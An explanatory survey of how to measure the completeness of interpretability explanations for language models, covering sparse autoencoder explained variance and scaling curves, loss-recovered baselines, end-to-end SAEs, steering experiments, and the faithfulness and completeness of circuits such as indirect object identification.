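*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that the linear part of the error consists largely of missing features. It compares SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it. This makes sense if a specialised SAE has room for medical features that a general one has to leave out.

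Some of the unexplained variance comes from features that a larger or more specialised SAE would find, and some may come from the SAE's mistakes about features it already has. A low explained variance may therefore reflect the SAE's limitations as well as the network's complexity.

The error also varies across text. Engels and colleagues predicted a large SAE's error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a single constant. This worked well, especially when the two SAEs were close in size. A larger SAE therefore has less error, but it reconstructs mostly the same tokens badly. When the average FVU is 20%, the error may be much higher on some kinds of text, and a small SAE, which takes little compute, could help to find them.

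### Does the error shrink to zero?

For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. The second term shrinks as the SAE grows, but slowly, and it takes about nine times as many latents to halve it. The table gives the value of the formula at several sizes.

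| Latents | FVU from the formula | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | Within the fitted range |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | Within the fitted range |
| About 1 million | 0.22 | Largest SAE in the fit |
| About 16 million | 0.20 | Extrapolated |
| About 1 billion | 0.19 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited | 0.186 | Extrapolated |

On this curve, going from one million latents to sixteen million would explain only another two percentage points of the variance. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, nearly all the improvement came from the linear part of the error shrinking, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same. At some other layers the nonlinear part also fell somewhat.

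Gao and colleagues had earlier found a curve of the same shape for GPT-4, using SAEs with up to 16 million latents. They hadn't expected the curve to need a constant for error that remains however large the SAE gets, because a large enough SAE can reproduce any activation. Scaling laws for language models have such a constant because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gao and colleagues kept the constant in theirs because their curve fitted much worse without it.

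In their fit, the constant is $e^{-1.32} k^{-0.085}$, where $k$ is the number of active latents. This gives about 0.20 for 32 active latents, 0.189 for 60 and 0.18 for 128. The value at 60 is close to the 0.186 for Gemma 2 9B, but this may be a coincidence, since the two fits used different models, texts and ways of scaling the activations.

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that some may be pure noise. To see how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 small. At those rates, halving the error would take about 34 million times as many latents for the noise and about 14 times as many for GPT-2 small. The experiment shows that noise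 would produce a nearly flat part of the curve, but it doesn't show that GPT-2's activations contain noise, because structure that is real but complicated might look the same.

The constant is not a proven floor. A term that falls as $n^{-0.04}$ drops by only 15% between 16,384 latents and one million, so it would be hard to tell from a constant using a few SAEs of different sizes, even though it approaches zero as $n$ grows. The fitted curve describes only the sizes that researchers have tried, and as Shi and colleagues note, it does not prove that some error is irreducible for every method.

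In principle the floor is zero even for an SAE with one active latent, because it could have a latent for every possible direction. For activations spread evenly over 768 dimensions, reaching an FVU of 10% this way would take more than $10^{380}$ latents. Such an SAE would be useless for understanding the network, because it would just list all the possible activations. Explained variance is therefore only a useful measure when the size of the explanation is limited, much as with predictions of the visual cortex. A more practical way to get below 0.186 would be to change the method, for example by allowing more active latents or adding parts that can represent dense structure. SAE scaling curves can't show whether some of the network has no short description of any kind.

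### Reconstructed and interpreted variance

Explained variance usually counts every latent, including those that nobody has interpreted. To measure the interpreted share, one can set the uninterpreted latents to zero and rebuild the activation from the rest. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this for a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, such as Mary and John.

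He trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on 2,000 of these sentences, using only the layer 9 activation at the last token. It explained 99.7% of the variance on new sentences of the same kind. He then kept only 15 latents that he had interpreted, each of which is mainly active when a particular name is the right answer. These 15 latents explained 30.7% of the variance.

We can't infer much about SAEs in general from the 99.7% score. The sentences come from templates with 16 names, seven places and seven objects, which allow only about 23,500 different sentences. An SAE with 87 latents active on average should reproduce them easily, and the score isn't comparable with scores on ordinary text.

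From the 30.7% figure, Munigety concludes that someone who describes this activation as representing the name "Mary" has characterised about a third of what it encodes. He looked only for latents that track names, so the figure is a lower limit on how much of the variance one could interpret. The other latents may encode the place, the object or the order of the words, and some might be just as easy to describe.

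Each of the 15 latents is tied to one name, so probably only one or a few are strongly active on any given sentence. Munigety found that the strongest latent on each sentence, whichever it was, explained 25% of the variance, and the strongest ten explained 84%. The 15 interpreted latents can't be expected to match that, since they are rarely active together.

Dividing variance among latents can also mislead, because the shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose two latents always contribute equal halves of the same vector. If we keep only one, the error is half as long as the vector, so the squared error is a quarter of the vector's squared length. Each latent alone therefore explains 75% of the variance, and the two shares add up to 150%. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the interpreted latents together, as Munigety did.

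Even this measure overstates how much the labels explain, because it uses each latent's exact activity. A label such as "the answer is Mary" describes roughly when the latent is active, but not how strongly. A stricter test would rebuild the activation from the labels alone.

Munigety describes a method that comes close to this, the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rebuilt activations explained 60 to 80% of the variance. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained about as much, but they represent an activation as a list of numbers instead of ordinary words.

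These descriptions are readable, but they make some claims about the input that anyone can check and find false. Further training doesn't make these errors less frequent. Broad claims about the topic are more reliable than specific details. A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is true, even one written entirely in plain English, because the score only measures how well the second model recovers the right vector from the text.

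### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

Researchers can also fail one step earlier, when the SAE's latents don't match the network's features. We usually can't check this because we don't know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues could check it in their experiment with artificial activations. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

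An SAE can reconstruct a feature perfectly without learning its direction. If a feature points east, for example, the SAE can rebuild it from two latents that point north-east and south-east, although each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the feature. The sparsity limit is supposed to prevent this. An SAE that can use only a few latents at a time should do better by learning the true direction, because that takes one active latent instead of two.

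The limit is much less strict than it seems, because there are thousands of latents to choose from. In the experiment's 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about a third with any given vector, so it accounts for about 11% of the vector's squared length. If we subtract that part and repeat the process on what remains, about $0.89^{20}$, or 10%, is left after 20 steps. A careful search could therefore explain about 90% of the variance with 20 active latents whose directions are unrelated to the true features.

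An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in a single step instead of searching like this, which helps explain why its score is lower. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that fits this explanation. SAEs that choose their latents one at a time reconstructed artificial activations well, but they still did badly at identifying the features because they exploited the overlaps between directions.

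Real SAEs also reach most of their explained variance early in training. One that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2 2B reached 80% after a twentieth of its training and 86% by the end. At the 80% mark, most of the latents' directions were still close to their random starting points.

### Why rare features suffer most

Missing a rare feature adds very little to an SAE's error. If a feature of strength $s$ is present with probability $p$, leaving it out adds about $p s^2$ to the average squared error. In the artificial activations, about 20 features of similar strength are present at once, so the total variance is about $20 s^2$. Missing one of the most common features, present in about one activation in 16, raises the FVU by about 0.3 percentage points. Missing one of the rarest, present in about one in 300,000, raises it by less than 0.00002 points. In training, learning the common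 feature therefore reduces the error about 20,000 times as much as learning the rare one.

The rarest 1,600 features, half the total, account for 0.7% of all feature activity in this setup. An SAE could miss all of them and still explain more than 99% of the variance. Using the spare latents to represent common features more precisely would probably reduce its error more than learning the rare ones, even if one feature took up several latents.

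For the same reason, explained variance can't show how many features an SAE has found. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features but explained about the same share of the variance as the other three. If the features it recovered were the most common ones, they account for almost 99% of all feature activity, so its remaining error must have come mainly from misjudging which features were present and how strong they were, rather than from missing features.

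### How much depends on the design of the SAE

These results may show a problem with particular SAEs. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a closely related design, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, whereas BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so the number can vary between activations. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit makes training less likely to settle on a wrong set of directions.

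They also ran all four designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which some features tend to occur together, as they presumably do in real networks. The last column gives the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 90% | 0.64 |
| TopK | 100 | 95% | 0.83 |
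| BatchTopK | 20 | 80% | 0.32 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89% | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 84% | 0.44 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 89% | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 77% | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84% | 0.38 |

TopK does best again, and here the SAEs that explain more variance generally match the features better. Explained variance is therefore some evidence that an SAE has recovered the features, at least when comparing SAEs on the same data. However, TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explain almost the same share of the variance, yet their similarity scores are 0.64 and 0.49.

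It isn't clear whether TopK's advantage carries over to real networks. Korznikov and colleagues doubt it, because partly random versions of a TopK SAE did nearly as well as a trained one on activations from Gemma-2 2B. But this is weak evidence against TopK, because they also argue that these tests can't reliably detect whether an SAE has found the right features.

Models that play board games offer a middle ground, since they are real trained networks and we know many of the facts they need to represent. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of a model trained on chess games. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on a test of whether a single latent identified each property of the board, such as which piece is on a given square. Linear probes, which were trained on labels for these properties, scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the activations contained the information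 but the SAEs had not isolated much of it. When several latents could be combined to reconstruct the board, the best SAEs scored 0.85. Doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 improved the scores on known board properties, even though the usual measures, which don't use those properties, did not distinguish the two sizes.

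## How much of the model's behaviour an explanation preserves

Explained variance counts everything in an activation, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers can get a closer measure of what the network uses by replacing an activation with the explanation's version of it, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much worse its predictions become. The score depends heavily on the baseline and text they choose.

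### Loss recovered and its baselines

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 2.4 to 9.1%.

Loss recovered compares the loss with the reconstruction in place to two others, the original loss and the loss when the layer's output is removed:

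$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0. The loss rises to 2.4 when we replace one layer's output with an SAE's reconstruction, and to 10.0 when we replace that output with zeros. The SAE then recovers $(10.0 - 2.4)/(10.0 - 2.0) = 95\%$ of the loss.

A loss of 10.0 is as bad as guessing at random among 22,000 tokens, so almost any reconstruction will look good by comparison. A milder baseline is mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average over many inputs. If this gives a loss of 4.0, the same SAE recovers only $(4.0 - 2.4)/(4.0 - 2.0) = 80\%$. The table lists other possible baselines, with invented losses.

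| Baseline | Its loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's output set to zero | 10.0 | 95% |
| Every token predicted from its overall frequency | 7.0 | 92% |
| The layer's output set to its average | 4.0 | 80% |
| A smaller model | 2.5 | 20% |
| A better small model | 2.3 | −33% |

The SAE is the same in every row, so we learn little from a score of 95% unless we also know the baseline, and knowing the three losses is better still.

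Loss can also stay the same while the predictions change. If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% in two places, and the altered model gives it 80% in one and 31.25% in the other, the average loss is identical. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this problem because it compares the model's full set of probabilities before and after the replacement, and is zero only if they are the same. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which trains SAEs on a model of patients' disease histories, reports the fraction of variance unexplained, how much the replacement changes the model's predictions, and how often the most probable token stays the same. The last two measures compare the new predictions with the original ones and need no baseline.

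### Measuring the gap in training compute

Developers may need a great deal of computing power to lower a model's loss by even 0.4. Researchers can therefore judge a gap of that size by asking how much compute it would take to train a model that is only as good as the one with the explanation inserted.

Suppose that loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the compute used in training. The share of the original compute that would give the degraded loss is then

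$$\frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{rebuilt}}}\right)^{20}.$$

Measured against the zeroed layer, an SAE that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.4 recovers 95% of it, but the resulting model would match one trained with only about 2.6% of the compute. Recovering 99% of the loss would match 46% of the compute, and recovering 99.9% would match 92%. The mean-ablation baseline, with a loss of 4.0, corresponds to about a millionth of the compute. A model that weak could predict little beyond the most basic patterns of text, so most of the range that loss recovered covers reflects abilities that very weak models already have. The exponent is only illustrative, but the last percentage point will matter a great deal whenever loss falls slowly with compute.

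Gao and colleagues used this measure in 2024 for a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE also recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activation, but they reported this figure only for completeness, because zeroing does so much damage that even a poor explanation can score well. GPT-4 is now old, but newer figures of this kind are hard to find.

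The 10% figure is a comparison of losses, not a measure of how much of GPT-4 researchers understood. Two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes, so the SAE didn't necessarily capture what a model with a tenth of the compute would learn. The SAE also replaced the activation at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, and replacing more layers would probably have raised the loss further. Like explained variance, the test counts latents that nobody has interpreted, so the result is an upper limit on how much anyone could explain by labelling them.

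A practical drawback of the measure is that it requires a curve of loss against compute for models trained in a similar way. For the largest models, usually only the developer has one.

### The 2023 argument about a 99% standard

Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had discussed the same problem in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between AI safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris objected that one can recover most of the loss without explaining anything about "the parts of your model that are actually smart". His example was GPT-2 small, a weak model whose loss is already most of the way from the mean-ablation loss to GPT-4's.

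Neel Nanda asked whether it would help to measure how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the same number and they would still have to decide how high it should be. Ryan Greenblatt proposed finding where the absolute loss falls on the curve of loss against training compute.

The best explanations that Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Nanda could point to were far from complete. One concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a passage, for example, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". Shlegeris guessed that replacing these heads with code that strictly followed this rule would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of the loss relative to mean ablation. Greenblatt said this fitted the results of their own tests.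 Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression, which means it lowers the probability of a word that the model was about to repeat from earlier in the text. Researchers had accounted for 77% of that head's effect across ordinary text, or 30 to 40% with a more specific explanation.

These percentages are much lower than the 98.2% for GPT-4, but they can't be compared with it directly. A person can read a rule for a head, and the rule is judged on its own, whereas an SAE's reconstruction can use millions of latents and their exact strengths. The low scores for written rules are probably a better guide to how well people understood these components, though both examples concern single kinds of attention head, and neither gives a figure for a whole model.

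Greenblatt estimated that a good explanation of a large model would need to account for about 99% of its performance. By his rough arithmetic, which he said he should check, an explanation of GPT-4 that scored less than 98% would capture no more than GPT-3.5's level of performance. He measured this against a simple baseline predictor that uses only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. An explanation that scored 97% might therefore leave out a dangerous ability that GPT-4 has but GPT-3.5 lacks.

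Nanda found this point compelling but doubted that 99% was necessary or achievable. One reason he gave was that inserting an explanation can disturb the network even when the explanation is right. For instance, replacing one head's output can change the scale of later activations or upset a balance in which two heads partly cancel. Shlegeris asked why anyone should blame the method when the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the network around the explanation, but acknowledged that this has its own difficulties. One difficulty is that the retrained parts might learn to compensate for the explanation's errors.

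Nanda's other reason was that GPT-4 is probably not 1% better than GPT-3.5 everywhere. He thought that most of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. This seems plausible, but it doesn't make a score of 97% more reassuring, because the average would be the same whether the explanation covered all of those places or none of them. Greenblatt similarly said that an explanation with a lower score might still include much that is specific to GPT-4, but that nobody could tell this from the score.

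A better test would use tasks on which the stronger model is far ahead. Greenblatt gave the example of interview-level programming problems, with rough scores of 50% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-3.5. An explanation that preserved a score of 40% would have to include something that GPT-3.5 lacks. A commenter on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* warned that this would be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, because success at such tasks is more sensitive to errors.

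Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, he saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

### A high-variance direction that hardly affects the output

Explained variance and preserved behaviour often rise together. Gao and colleagues found that when they changed only the number of latents, the loss gap varied smoothly with the reconstruction error. But Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that the two don't always rise together when SAEs differ in how they were trained.

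An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce an activation. Braun and colleagues instead put the SAE's output into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same. They call this end-to-end training. In a third version, they also trained the SAE to keep the activations at later layers close to the originals. The table compares SAEs at layer 6 that raise the loss by similar amounts. Without an SAE, the loss is about 3.14.

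| What the SAE learns to preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs about twice as many active latents as either of the others to preserve the model's behaviour about equally well, so it must be using some of its latents to reproduce things that have little effect on the predictions.

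Braun and colleagues mapped the latents from two SAEs at layer 10, placing similar directions close together. One region contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE but only two from the SAE that preserves predictions and later activations. The latents in this region had no obvious subject in common, but they pointed away from the direction in which the activations vary most. That direction is almost exactly that of the unusually long activation at the first token of each passage.

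Braun and colleagues tested whether the direction matters at later tokens by replacing each activation's component along it with one from a different passage. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions of greatest variance. The component's exact value seems almost irrelevant after the first token, yet the ordinary SAE still reproduced it faithfully. The other SAE reproduced it almost perfectly at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly afterwards (0.262).

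The 593 latents are more than 1% of the SAE's original 46,080, and some have a clear meaning. Labelling them would raise coverage of components, and perhaps of variance, but add little to coverage of behaviour. But they point only partly along this direction, so they may also carry information that the model uses. The KL divergence of 0.01 is also an average over web text, so the effect on particular passages could be larger.

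An SAE can get most of an activation wrong without doing much harm to the model's predictions. At layer 10, for tokens after the first, the SAE trained only on predictions produced activations that were on average 15% as long as the originals. Shrinking an activation to 15% of its length gives a squared error of at least $0.85^2$, or 72%, of its squared length, even if the direction is perfect. The loss was still similar to the ordinary SAE's, because the network rescales activations to a standard size before it uses them.

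Preserving the predictions doesn't guarantee that the network reaches them in the same way. The SAE trained only on predictions left the activations at later layers much further from the originals than the ordinary SAE did, so the model may have computed similar predictions differently. Braun and colleagues added the third version to reduce this risk, and its later activations were about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE's. The loss alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which would be a bigger problem for explaining how the model works than for predicting what it will say.

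### A low-variance component that often decides the answer

A component with little variance can have a large effect. In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, for example, the part of a concept's vector that accounted for 6 to 7% of its variance had much more influence than the rest.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. It computes each direction by measuring how small changes to an activation affect the outputs, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

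They then asked the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to talk about each concept, recorded the activation just before it replied, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a vector for that concept. They split each vector into a part made from 16 of the token directions, which held the 6 to 7%, and a remainder.

In the test, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If it was about to say "soccer", they swapped soccer for another sport that was not among its ten most likely answers. The swap succeeded if the new sport became one of its five most likely answers. Swaps succeeded 59% of the time with the parts made from token directions, 5% with the remainders, and 88% with the token directions themselves.

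The researchers also tested how the remainder had its effect. They repeated the swap while holding the activation's components along the relevant token directions at their original values. The 5% fell to zero, which suggests that the remainder worked only by changing those components in later layers.

This experiment is weaker evidence of how influence is divided between the two parts than it appears. The researchers chose the token directions for their effect on what the model says, then tested whether the model said something different, so a large effect is partly a result of that choice. They also rescaled both changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector and the remainder is about 97% as long, so equalising them enlarges the smaller part nearly fourfold relative to the larger one. The result shows that the smaller part has much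 more effect for its size, but not how the two would compare at their natural sizes. Reaching the top five is also easier than changing the model's answer.

A second experiment answers the first objection and uses a stricter test. The researchers used 90 prompts in which the model must infer an unspoken fact before it can answer. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it must first identify the animal as a spider. The researchers swapped the vector representing the unspoken fact, so the answer they tested for was different from the concept they changed. Swapping the part made from token directions, which held 10 to 15% of the variance, made the new answer the model's first choice in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when the relevant token directions were held fixed.

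The remainder had more effect here than in the first experiment, and for other kinds of behaviour it may matter most. In a test with eight passages, the researchers changed the token directions for the passage's language, for example from Spanish to French. The model almost always answered as if the passage were in the new language when asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but usually kept writing in the original language when asked to continue the passage. It evidently still had the information needed to write Spanish outside the changed directions. A component's share of the effect can therefore be near 100% for one behaviour and near zero for another, so any single weighting by effect depends on which behaviours are chosen.

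### Averages and rare behaviour

Given these results, the size of the remainder is a poor guide to its importance. A large remainder can be harmless if the network hardly uses the variance in it, and a small one can contain the part that decides an answer. Measuring loss instead of variance helps with the first problem but only partly with the second, because loss is usually averaged over ordinary text, which can hide errors on a few inputs.

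An average gap of 0.4 could mean that the explanation raises the loss slightly on every token, or that it raises the loss by 10 on 4% of tokens and leaves it unchanged on the rest. As with explained variance, the rarer a failure is, the less it changes the average. If a behaviour involves one token in 100,000, and leaving it out of the explanation raises the loss on that token by 10, the average loss rises by 0.0001. In the example with the zeroed layer, loss recovered would fall by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

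Anthropic's researchers found a less extreme version of this in a real model. At every token position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active token directions that did not correspond to words the model was about to say. This changed most predictions on ordinary text much less than it changed answers to questions that required an unspoken step. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on those questions fell to nearly zero. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments, but it translated worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

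The researchers also disabled the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at passing token directions from one position to another. This changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads instead. But when they added a concept to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought, it named the concept in only 9% of trials, down from 54% before the heads were disabled. An explanation that omitted those heads could match the original model's top prediction at 95% of positions and still miss most of what supports this ability.

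Averages can also hide differences between examples, including effects in opposite directions. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a latent that seemed important for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, but was involved only when the name that appears twice came first. It also describes steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to push a model towards some behaviour. On average, one vector moved the model's answers steadily in the intended direction, but it moved them in the opposite direction for a significant share of the questions. The note recommends reporting the variation between examples beside the average. KL divergence would also help when comparing predictions, because it can't be negative, so changes on different tokens can't cancel out.

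For an explanation of a whole model, one could report the share of tokens on which the predictions change by more than some amount, and the results on tasks where only strong models do well. But a behaviour affects these figures only if it occurs in the test text. Braun and colleagues tested their SAEs on 500 passages of 1,024 tokens, a reasonable number for measuring an average. If a behaviour occurs independently on one token in a million, a test of that size has a 60% chance of containing no example of it. One would eventually find an example by testing more text, but if the behaviour appears only in unusual circumstances, it may be quicker to write prompts that create them.

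## How complete circuits and attribution graphs are

Researchers can try to explain one behaviour at a time instead of averaging over all kinds of text. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that they believe carries out one task, and an attribution graph maps what happens in the network on a single prompt. Both leave out most of the network. Several scores measure how much of the relevant computation they leave out, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

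### The circuit for indirect objects

One of the most studied circuits, mentioned earlier, finishes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does it. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

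The researchers worked backwards from the output. To test whether an attention head directly affects a later part of the network, they replaced what it sends there with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. Three heads, called name movers, copy a name to the output. Four others stop the name movers from copying the repeated name, and these rely on further heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

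The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position. Neither figure includes the MLP layers (layers of neurons), which the researchers left in place throughout. Knocking out every MLP layer except the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are not enough on their own.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

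Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the average when only the circuit $C$ is working. To switch off a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves information about the sentence's grammar but removes information about which name is repeated. They judged the circuit on three criteria:

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
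- Completeness: $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ knocked out".
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ such that knocking out $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference to the circuit.

The circuit's gap in faithfulness was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance.

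The completeness criterion tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant parts of the model. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right answer, and either alone gives a logit difference of 3.5. A circuit with only the first route is perfectly faithful. But if we knock out that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference drops to 0 while the model's stays at 3.5. The definition of minimality includes $K$ because, in a circuit with both routes, removing a head from one changes nothing until the other is gone.

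GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, though only four had closely resembled name movers before the knockout. It's debatable whether a head that mostly matters in a damaged network is part of how the intact network does the task.

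Even with the backups, the circuit was incomplete. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the model. Then they searched for bad cases by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The subsets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious meaning.

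They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that lower the right name's score. Its gap in faithfulness was only 0.1, so it kept about 97% of the performance, more than the full circuit. But tests on random subsets quickly showed that it was less complete, so choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the worse explanation.

The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives Mary something, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did not have this effect. They concede that someone could have found these passages without knowing the circuit. They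 also found that some heads behave differently on these passages, in a way the account doesn't explain. The 87% figure, measured on the original templates, may therefore not hold for similar sentences.

### Finding both inputs to a gate

Redundancy also affects how researchers find circuits. They usually compare a normal run of the model with a corrupted one, whose input lacks the information needed for the task. They can break one component in the normal run or repair one in the corrupted run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines both methods and sorts connections into three types of gate. The table shows what each method reveals about a gate with two inputs.

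| Gate | Break one input in the normal run | Repair one input in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | Output lost, so the input is found | No change, so the input is missed |
| OR (needs either) | No change, so the input is missed | Output restored, so the input is found |
| ADDER (sums both) | Output falls, so the input is found | Output rises, so the input is found |

A method that only breaks components tends to miss backups, and one that only repairs components will miss parts that must work together.

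How good a circuit looks also depends on what value replaces the output of each component left out of it. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a component with the same nonzero output on every test sentence. Leaving it out looks disastrous if we replace its output with zero, but harmless if we use its output from another sentence.

### Testing what each part does

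An 87% score shows that a set of heads accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, but not that each head does what its name suggests. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, also tests the descriptions of what each component does. The researcher first writes down what information each component is supposed to carry, then replaces the component's output with its output on a randomly chosen input that agrees on that information but may differ in every other way. Components that supposedly don't matter get outputs from completely random inputs. If the model still performs well after all these swaps, the descriptions pass the test.

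For example, suppose the hypothesis is that certain heads encode only the position of the repeated name. In the sentence about Mary and John, we could replace those heads' outputs with their outputs from "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Bob handed a ball to". The second name is the repeated one in both sentences, so the model should still answer "Mary". In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of the effect of disrupting the heads that use this signal, while changing the position had at least 88%. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network at once, so small errors in many descriptions can add up.

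A vague description can pass causal scrubbing. If a component is described as carrying everything about the input, no swaps are allowed and the score is perfect. A causal scrubbing score is therefore informative only alongside the descriptions being tested.

### Six circuits and a benchmark

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran statistical tests on six published circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning that people had built them into a model by hand. The other four came from trained models: the indirect object circuit, a circuit of induction heads, one for completing code documentation, and one for continuing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The strictest tests had three requirements:

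- The circuit and the full model should beat each other about equally often, with the circuit ahead on roughly 40 to 60% of examples.
- Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the original model's.
- Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless connection that someone has added at random.

The synthetic circuits behaved as expected, but none of the other four passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed two, and the documentation circuit passed the test for unnecessary connections. In two circuits, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well they matched the model. All four were still far better than random parts of the network.

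The first requirement is oddly strict because it depends on how often the circuit does better than the model, not on how much better. A circuit that is 1% worse than the model on every example fails, while one that is slightly better on half the examples and much worse on the rest can pass. To pass, a circuit only has to avoid a statistically significant violation, which is easier when the test uses fewer examples. These results are good evidence that published circuits are imperfect, but they don't show how much is missing.

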